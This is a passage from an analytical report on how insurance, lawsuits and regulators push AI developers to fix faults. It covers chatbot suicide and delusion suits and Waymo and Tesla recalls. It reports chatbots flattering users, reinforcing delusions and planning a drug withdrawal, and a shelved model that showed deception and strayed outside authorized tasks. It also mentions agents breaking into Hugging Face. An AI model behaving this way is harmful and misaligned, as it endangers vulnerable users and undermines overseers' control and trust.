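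This formula is still a proposal, and no insurer appears to have published prices that depend on a model's test results. The closest product may be one from Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October 2026. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor plans to monitor all of a customer's AI agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. A company that does both the monitoring and the insuring would quickly learn which behaviors cost money, but it would also have a reason to block more actions than necessary.

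Insurers could also find out which models are safest by pooling their customers' claims. An insurer can learn almost nothing from one travel agency that has a claim every five years, but 500 such agencies using the same model would have about 100 claims a year. The insurer could compare that record with the record of agencies using a competing model and set premiums accordingly. Agencies would then have a reason to switch to the safer model, and the developer of the other model would have a reason to ask the insurer what the claims were about.

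But premiums may stop reflecting faults in the underlying AI models. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore advises insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, at least for now. If they follow that advice, a travel agency's insurer will pay when the agency set up its chatbot badly, but not when the model itself made something up. The insurer would then have little reason to study the model's faults, and those faults would not affect the premium.

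## What lawsuits over chatbots have changed so far

Insurers have little influence over the companies that train the most capable models, so pressure from liability has to come from lawsuits against the companies themselves. Families began suing chatbot companies over deaths in 2024. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT led people to kill or harm themselves, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. OpenAI and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, have both changed their products since the first suits, but it is harder to say whether they did so because of the suits.

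### Six cases and their dates

| Case | Harm | Filed | Model, and whether it was still on offer at filing | Behavior alleged | Related product change | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | Character.AI's chatbots; service still running | Encouraging suicide | No open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Judge let it proceed, May 2025; settled, January 2026 |
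| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Death of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GPT-4o; yes | Continuing conversations about suicide, flattery | Parental controls, September 2025 | Joined with similar suits, February 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A man killed his mother and himself, August 2025 | 29 December 2025 | GPT-4o; yes | Agreeing with delusions | GPT-4o left ChatGPT, February 2026 | Judge refused to halt it, April 2026 |
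| Anonymous stalking suit against OpenAI | Harassment of a woman by her former boyfriend, before April 2026 | 9 April 2026 | GPT-4o; no longer in ChatGPT | Reinforcing delusions, writing false clinical reports | The man's account suspended | Temporary order to keep it suspended |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Several deaths and harm to minors, mostly 2025–2026 | 1 June 2026 | Several, up to GPT-5.5; GPT-5.5 yes | Flattery, human-like talk, no age checks | Parental controls already existed | Pending |
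| Epilepsy suit against OpenAI | Death of a patient, 2026 | October 2026 | ChatGPT; version unclear | Planning her withdrawal from an anti-seizure drug | Too recent | Pending |

Two of the first complaints came much sooner after the harm than the average malpractice claim does, probably because the conversations were easy to find. Adam Raine's parents sued 137 days after he died. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Megan Garcia sued in the same year that her son, Sewell Setzer, died.

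These lawsuits depend on someone looking for the chatbot's role in a death. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines write that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched their son's devices. Other families may never search, or may not be able to unlock the phone. Nobody knows how many similar deaths never lead to a claim.

The courts have moved much more slowly than the families who sued. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By August the new judge had approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case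 Update*. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT ten days after the February order, so a verdict will come too late to affect it.

Some of the suits also overlap, which limits how much OpenAI can learn from them. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI has to pay lawyers to fight all eight but learns little more than it would from one. Similarly, the conversations of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man in *Lyons*, led to two suits, one over his suicide and the other over his mother's death (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

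### What an engineer can learn from a complaint

The Raines' complaint is specific enough for developers to use as a fault report. OpenAI ran software that scored each of Adam's messages for signs of self-harm. The Raines say it flagged 377 of them, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. No safeguard ended the conversations, and the last image Adam sent scored 0% for risk.

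An engineer could learn from this that the detector judged messages one at a time, so it could miss a danger that was obvious from months of earlier messages, and that a flag did not trigger anything strong enough to interrupt the conversation. The Raines also point out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text, and they argue that OpenAI could have used similar technology here.

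The family also blames OpenAI's written rules. They say the *Model Spec*, the company's rulebook for ChatGPT's behavior, required the model to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. Rewriting a contradictory rule is among the easiest fixes a developer can make, although the model may then need retraining to follow it. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the model to refuse any prompt that encouraged self-harm, and the family argues that later versions weakened this, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Engineers can check that claim by testing the model on the same conversations under the old and new rules.

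Developers can't learn from the complaint how sensitive to make a detector. The Raines cite OpenAI's statement that its detector is up to 99.8% accurate. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A detector that wrongly flagged 0.2% of them each week would produce 1.4 million weekly false alarms. OpenAI would have to decide what happens to those people, and one family's transcript contains no information about them. Ending the conversation, which the Raines want, might also leave some suicidal users more alone. Whether it would is a question for clinical research, and a court is badly placed to answer it.

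Lawyers also choose the evidence in a complaint to win the case. The Raines' complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released two weeks after Adam died. The admission shows that OpenAI could make GPT-4o too flattering by accident, but it doesn't cover the version Adam used. For an engineer, the transcripts in a complaint are more reliable than its explanation of why the model behaved that way.

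*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also combines a record of the chatbot's behavior with a theory about OpenAI's motives. It quotes GPT-4o telling a desperate user, hours before her death, that anyone in her position would probably feel as she did. It then attributes the reply to a design that maximizes the time people spend with the product. Discovery may support or refute that theory.

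The closest real case to Martin's is the epilepsy suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the patient's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Their legal theory, that ChatGPT was practicing medicine without a license, covers a very wide range of conversations. The behavior they describe is much narrower, and a developer could immediately start testing for it by asking the chatbot about stopping other drugs.

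Other alleged behaviors would be hard to detect even with the transcript. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, who had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Many of the messages might look harmless on their own, since people discuss pessimistic philosophy for good reasons. A developer would need to measure how a user's outlook changes over weeks, and even then it couldn't be sure the chatbot had caused the change.

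Florida's suit is broader and less useful as a guide for developers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) covers suicides and shootings, as well as invented court cases, bad tax advice and the decline of critical thinking. For its design claim, Florida has to describe a safer alternative. It suggests building ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint" and listening to OpenAI's own safety scientists. Neither suggestion would help an engineer decide which behaviors to change.

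Some of the complaint's evidence is easier for developers to use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chats of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. A developer could calculate the same percentages for every new model and compare them. Such messages would be warning signs, though the developer would still have to check that less flattery means fewer delusions.

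Another lawsuit shows how the two sides can describe the same behavior at different levels of generality. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her lawyers could reply that some users were bound to ask for help with violence, which is the foreseeability problem that Yao and Ball describe.

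### How little a settlement or verdict adds

Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google without any finding about Character.AI's design. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers said they would keep working together on youth safety. Character.AI knows what it agreed to, but other developers would learn only that it preferred to settle.

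*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the judge let the suit proceed in May 2025, before it settled, and that by June 2026 courts had rejected attempts to defend chatbots with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. These rulings give the whole industry more reason to expect that lawsuits over chatbots could be costly, but they don't identify which behavior to change.

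Designers could also learn from two March 2026 verdicts against social media companies that features meant to prolong use can create liability. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, and a California jury awarded $6 million to a user who blamed Meta and Google for an addiction. Tech Justice Law's *March 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) explains that the juries accepted that an app's design can cause harm separately from the posts on it. The first award was more than 60 times the second mainly because a state sued over many users and the other plaintiff sued alone, so the difference doesn't show which features are most dangerous.

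Courts can be much more precise when they issue an *injunction*, an order to do or stop doing something. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to produce false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). Four days later a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

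That order was a highly specific and timely signal, but it was very narrow. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the order did not require it to look for other users doing the same thing.

### Asking courts to order design changes

Tech Justice Law and two university centers want courts to issue broader orders about design. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and court orders, from tobacco to data privacy. They conclude that damages alone are unlikely to prevent future harm, especially when a company can easily pay them out of its profits. They want courts to combine damages with orders of three kinds:

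- *Prevention.* A court could ban replies that use emotional manipulation to keep someone talking, limit what a chatbot remembers between sessions, or give minors a version that doesn't imitate a human.
- *Mitigation.* Users would get better controls and a way to report harm, with deadlines for the company's response.
- *Governance.* An independent monitor would audit the company, and its important documents would go into a public archive.

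One of the governance proposals is a good answer to the problem of learning from only a handful of claims. Chapman and colleagues suggest "universal-holdout experiments", in which a company withholds new features from a random group of users and compares that group with everyone else. Independent surveys would record how the users are doing. Deaths would still be too rare to compare, but such an experiment could show within months whether a feature makes people lonelier or more dependent.

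They leave out two popular remedies, employee training and asking users for consent, because neither has done much to improve products. They are also realistic about user controls, which few people have used in the past.

The argument that damages are not enough rests on past cases in other industries, without a comparison group. Tech Justice Law also represents many of the people suing chatbot companies, so it benefits from stronger remedies. In practice, a court also has to know which feature to ban. Chapman and colleagues say that harmful designs are increasingly well understood for social media but only "beginning to be identified" for chatbots. An order that listed GPT-4o's faults might fit later models badly, and the parties would have to go back to court to change it.

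Florida asks the court to order five precise steps for handling data about children under 13, including written notice and verifiable parental consent. It could be this precise because a federal rule already contained those steps. It had no such rule to copy for conversations with suicidal or deluded users, so it asks the court more generally to forbid unfair practices and misleading statements about risk. The Raines made more concrete requests, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. They asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide and self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

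No court has yet ordered changes like these for a chatbot. The closest example is the August 2026 settlement between Meta and a group of states. It requires Meta to add protections for young users of Facebook and Instagram, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* notes that important decisions about how to implement and evaluate them have yet to be made.

### Did the suits cause the changes?

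The best evidence that a suit changed a chatbot comes from the weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post the same day about planned safeguards, including better blocking of content and easier access to emergency services. The company also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, which is close to what the Raines alleged. In September it announced parental controls, one of the four measures the Raines had demanded.

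But a company can't plan a set of safeguards in an afternoon. OpenAI must have started at least some of this work before it read the complaint, though it may have known that a suit was coming. It was also under pressure from several other directions:

- In June 2025 the *New York Times* described users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions.
- In early August researchers posing as teenagers reported that ChatGPT gave them dangerous advice about drugs, dieting and self-harm.
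- Later that month a bipartisan group of state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children.
- In October California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.
- On 28 October two US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia sued but only one day after a bill was introduced in Congress, so the ban is weak evidence that the suit influenced the company. The announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but this doesn't prove much, because companies have good reasons not to credit a lawsuit they are still fighting.

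The lawsuits contributed to these pressures too. Journalists learned the details of Adam Raine's conversations from the complaint, and grieving parents who had sued testified to Congress. A suit could therefore influence a company through newspapers and legislators without a judge ruling on it, as Graham suspected some lawsuits over cars did.

Pressure from users has sometimes worked against pressure from lawsuits. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months, during which several families sued over it. When OpenAI finally retired the model, the company noted that few people still used it. Low use may fully explain the decision, or the lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep GPT-4o for a small group of enthusiasts.

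The Raine suit probably affected when OpenAI released parental controls and how prominently it announced them. It is much less clear that OpenAI would never have built them without the suit. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026) makes the stronger claim that verdicts and settlements are changing how technology companies behave, but its examples are social media and ride-hailing companies, which have already lost at trial.

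There is also little evidence that the changes made users safer. In June 2026 Florida complained that parents could use the controls only if the family linked its accounts, and even then received alerts only in "limited situations". Parental controls are the kind of visible precaution that a company uncertain about the law would choose, whether or not they prevent deaths.

Controls for minors also miss many of the people in these suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths described in the lawyers' request to coordinate the cases. The victims were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so even with perfect age checks, these controls would not have applied to three of them. Public anger about children may have led companies to focus on who uses a chatbot rather than how it talks to desperate adults.

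### Two changes that needed no court

OpenAI has twice acted faster than any lawsuit could have made it. In late April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o so eager to please that users mocked it online, and the company withdrew the update within days. In its published account, OpenAI blamed changes in training, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and admitted that it had no test for flattery before the release. OpenAI therefore learned which behavior was wrong and what had probably caused it, and could add the missing test.

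Adam Raine had died about two weeks before the update came out, so withdrawing it returned users to roughly the version he had been talking to. User complaints caught the update's problem because millions of people could see that the chatbot had suddenly started praising terrible ideas. Almost nobody could see a private conversation that had been getting worse for months, and it took a lawsuit to make that slower change public.

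In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI found these specific behaviors before they could hurt any customers. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

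Liability may deserve some credit for this decision. In the economic model, a firm that expects to pay for harm looks for faults before release, and by September OpenAI faced many lawsuits. But the company had other reasons to be careful that autumn, including its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more willing to act on bad test results, but it couldn't have learned from them that this model was deceptive, because nobody outside the company had used it.

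Internal tests also depend on somebody thinking to check for a problem. OpenAI hadn't thought to measure flattery in April 2025, and a test of short conversations would not reveal safeguards that weaken after months. Complaints are most useful for finding problems that the tests leave out.

### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died. In January 2026 it and Google agreed in principle to settle with the families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Futurism reported that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

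None of these reports shows that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. The company had also banned some of its keenest users and faced competition from much larger firms. The effect on incentives is the same whatever the cause, because a company in that position is close to judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages. A California jury awarded $6 million to a single social media user. At $6 million each, $32 million would cover about five such claims, and only if no other creditor took a share.

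Character.AI says its chatbots will keep running despite its financial troubles. Buyers in bankruptcy auctions can usually take over a business without most of its old debts, so the new owner may never pay for past injuries. It would be liable for new ones, which gives it a reason to find out what went wrong before. The most useful records for this are the old conversations and the files from the settled cases. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats for understandable privacy reasons, and Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects those users, but without their data the new owner may have to rediscover the faults that harmed them.

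The families also sued Google, which partly makes up for Character.AI's lack of money. Character.AI's two founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned to it. Google can easily pay damages, so it has a continuing reason to care what the companies it works with release. Ball would see this as another case of plaintiffs going after the richest company available. But suing Google may also be the only way for damages to keep giving developers a financial reason to change their chatbots once the company that ran the chatbot has no money left to lose.

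## Automated driving as seen by courts, insurers and a regulator

Automated driving is better suited than chatbots to comparing lawsuits with other ways of judging an AI system. American courts, insurers and the national road safety agency have all dealt with it, whereas lawsuits over chatbots are too recent for a fair comparison. Most of the evidence concerns Tesla and Waymo. Tesla sells cars with driver-assistance software, such as Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver is supposed to pay attention. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

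### A verdict six years after the crash

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

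In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury had to decide whether the car had a design defect or inadequate warnings, divide the blame, and set the damages. On 1 August 2025, it found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis from a defense-side law firm, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

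Tesla's share of the compensation was $43 million, which implies that the jury valued the whole harm at about $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes $243 million.

Tesla's engineers can't tell from these numbers what to change. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla could respond by renaming the product, blocking it on roads like the one in Key Largo, or watching drivers more closely, and a finding of 33% is compatible with all three. Babcock's complaint that juries in car cases say whether a company is liable but not why applies here. The trial evidence was much more specific than the verdict, but Tesla had most of it before the jury did.

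The verdict came six years and three months after the crash. By then Tesla had greatly improved its technology, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, as did the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

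The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Supporters of liability might welcome that, since Frakes and Jena found that malpractice law improved care mainly when courts held doctors to a higher standard than local custom. But a carmaker can only meet a higher standard if it knows what that standard requires. The Chamber also calls the punitive damages excessive. They are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about one and a half times the total compensation, so whether the judges find them excessive may depend on which figure they use.

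### What insurance claims per mile can measure

Insurers have produced a much better measure of how safe Waymo's cars are overall. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims involving Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. They looked at *third-party liability claims*, in which other people seek payment for injuries or damaged property. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes two rounds of the comparison. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles and used a human benchmark adjusted for zip code, since some neighborhoods have more claims than others. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and added a benchmark for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

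| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction compared with recent cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 26 injury claims to two. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result and helped write the study, but another comparison, based on police reports over 7.1 million miles, also favored Waymo, with 55% fewer crashes and 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries. The claims study is getting old, though, and covers about an eighth of the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had passed by February 2026. Good results in four cities also may not carry over to snow or unfamiliar roads.

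An insurer could use these figures to set a fair premium for Waymo's whole fleet. But two injury claims are far too few for an engineer to tell whether the car handles left turns, lane changes or encounters with school buses badly.

Injury claims are also too few to reveal a new fault quickly. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, which would produce about eight injury claims a year at the study's rate. Suppose a software update doubled that rate. Using the same method and standard of proof as for the chatbot developer with two claims a year, Waymo would need about 13 months of claims to detect the increase, and it would have replaced the software long before then.

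### Reporting crashes within five days

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can require car companies to report on their products and recall defective ones. Its older warning system relied partly on liability claims. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that manufacturers had to report a death only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect, and reported only once a quarter. Their reports didn't identify cars with automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA concluded that this information was inadequate and came too late for it to follow up on important crashes. The agency was justifying its own newer system, but its objections are what one would expect from the figures on malpractice claims.

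In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes directly to it. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021) says the agency served the order on 108 companies and required some reports within 24 hours. NHTSA made minor changes to the order that August. It amended the order again in 2023, partly in ways the industry had requested, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

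The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes in which the automated system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. There are two deadlines:

- *Five days after the company hears of the crash.* This applies if somebody dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflates. For driverless systems, it also applies if a vehicle needs towing.
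- *The 15th of the following month.* This applies to less serious crashes of driverless systems, mainly those that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

A company can't wait to report until it has confirmed what happened. Even an unverified news story or a lawsuit starts the reporting period, so a liability claim can also lead to a report. Late or false reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

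NHTSA relaxed the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five because the one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tend to call the agency about notable crashes anyway. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001*.

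Reports include how the car was moving before the crash, the worst injury anyone alleges, and a written narrative. NHTSA publishes most of this, but a company can ask it to withhold the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. A rival's engineers would probably learn the most from those three items. Reporting takes companies an estimated 19,208 hours a year together, about the work of ten full-time employees.

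The agency can also act on patterns that would be hard to prove in a lawsuit. For example, a patient harmed because an ambulance arrived late may never find out that a robotaxi was in the way. In July 2026 the agency's head told the industry to fix what he called a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) adds that cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, and that companies had until the end of the month to present solutions.

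### Recalls that name one behavior

In a software recall, the company usually sends its cars an update. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) shows how precise a recall can be. It covers a feature that let some cars testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving software roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The report lists seven conditions for this, including that the driver had enabled the feature, the car had detected no relevant pedestrians nearby, and every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla agreed to disable the feature on all 53,822 affected cars.

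Tesla had released the rolling-stop feature in October 2020. It met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall the next day. The decision came within ten days of the first meeting, but by then drivers had been able to use the feature for 15 months. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops, so there was no known harm to sue over. It already knew what its cars were doing, because its engineers had designed them to do it, but it needed someone to object. This supports Tietz's view that manufacturers often know about the risk already.

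Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, for a later recall, is similarly specific. The maneuvers it lists include leaving certain turn-only lanes to continue straight.

### From a stopped school bus to a software update

Waymo's problem with school buses was an accident of design, which makes it more like a chatbot's bad advice. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and NHTSA's records give the dates:

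- *Mid-September 2025.* Waymo finished the broad rollout of software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do.
- *22 September.* A Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo found this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off.
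- *October.* Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more common and found the cause.
- *17 October.* NHTSA opened an investigation.
- *30 October.* A Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update.
- *5–17 November.* Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- *10 December.* Waymo filed the recall report.

The first cars received the fix 44 days after the first known incident, and the last after 56. According to the report, Waymo had programmed its cars to move out of the way of buses. With the new prediction method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove off.

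Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its cars drove roughly 14 million miles in those seven weeks. At the rate in the Swiss Re study, they would have had about one injury claim from all causes, and the school bus problem would not have contributed to it.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order didn't reveal the problem either, because there was no crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report about the Atlanta incident prompted the investigation. Because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents. It was right, but its investigation had depended on someone filming a near miss and a journalist reporting it.

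It's also unclear how much NHTSA contributed to the fix. Waymo's monitoring had recorded the first case 25 days before the investigation opened, and the company decided to recall the software only after it had updated every car. The investigation may have sped up the decision of 30 October. Fear of a lawsuit over an injured child may have mattered too, since Waymo owns and operates its cars and could not easily blame anyone else. The recall's clearest contribution was a public explanation of the fault, which Waymo's competitors could use to check their own software.

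### Why the violations continued

Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that by January the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, looked into an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car passed a school bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it stopped correctly. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

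So the same behavior had at least two causes, and the November update addressed only one. Waymo could verify that its cars no longer moved off to avoid blocking a bus, but this didn't show whether they still passed buses. The school district was in a good position to check that because its buses had cameras.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. It lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, which is hard to reconcile with the district's earlier count of 24. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citations since March. If so, the inquiry began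 about eight months after the last citation.

### Courts, insurers and NHTSA on the four tests

| | Court (*Benavides*) | Insurance claims (Waymo) | NHTSA (reports and recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Low in the verdict, higher in the evidence | Low: one rate for all driving | High: recalls name a maneuver and sometimes its cause |
| Timeliness | Six years and three months to a verdict | About 13 months to notice a doubling of injuries | Five days for serious crashes; 25 days from the first bus incidents to an investigation |
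| Coverage | Injured people who sue | Crashes that lead to a claim | Nearly all serious crashes; near misses only if somebody notices |
| Accuracy | Both sides tested the evidence, but the appeal is pending | Good for overall safety, if the human benchmark is fair | Reports include crashes the software didn't cause; the bus recall missed a second cause |

NHTSA does best on specificity and timeliness, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the court. The agency's quick successes involved cars breaking a clear traffic rule, while the jury in *Benavides* had the much harder task of deciding how far a carmaker must go to protect people from an inattentive driver.

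NHTSA has struggled with that question too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The recall came 20 months before the verdict but more than four years after the crash in Key Largo. By the following April, the agency was investigating whether the update had worked.

### Why driving may flatter regulation

A regulator of chatbots would lack several of NHTSA's advantages. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, and insurers know how often human drivers cause claims over the same distance. A chatbot developer can count conversations, but nobody knows how often people get dangerous dosing advice from relatives or websites, so the developer has no human benchmark for the chatbot's error rate.

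Crashes are also hard to hide, and even the near misses in Austin were on video, whereas most conversations with a chatbot are private. If a regulator ordered chatbot developers to report every serious injury within five days of learning about it, most would have little to report because they would rarely learn about such injuries.

NHTSA can also demand records and force a recall, but no American agency has a general power to recall a chatbot. Repairing a chatbot would be no harder than repairing Waymo's cars. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days because it owns every car, and a developer that runs its own chatbot has the same control over it.

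The biggest difference may be that traffic law had already defined most of the bad behavior. Texas required drivers to stop for school buses long before Waymo existed. In July 2026, the federal government was still developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Even without such rules of its own, NHTSA has been able to name specific faults. Some chatbot behaviors would be almost as easy to define, such as the dosing advice that Martin received. But nothing like a traffic code covers a chatbot that spends three months agreeing with a lonely teenager that life is suffering, and an agency would have to decide which of those messages broke a rule.

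## What regulation and incident reporting add and what they miss

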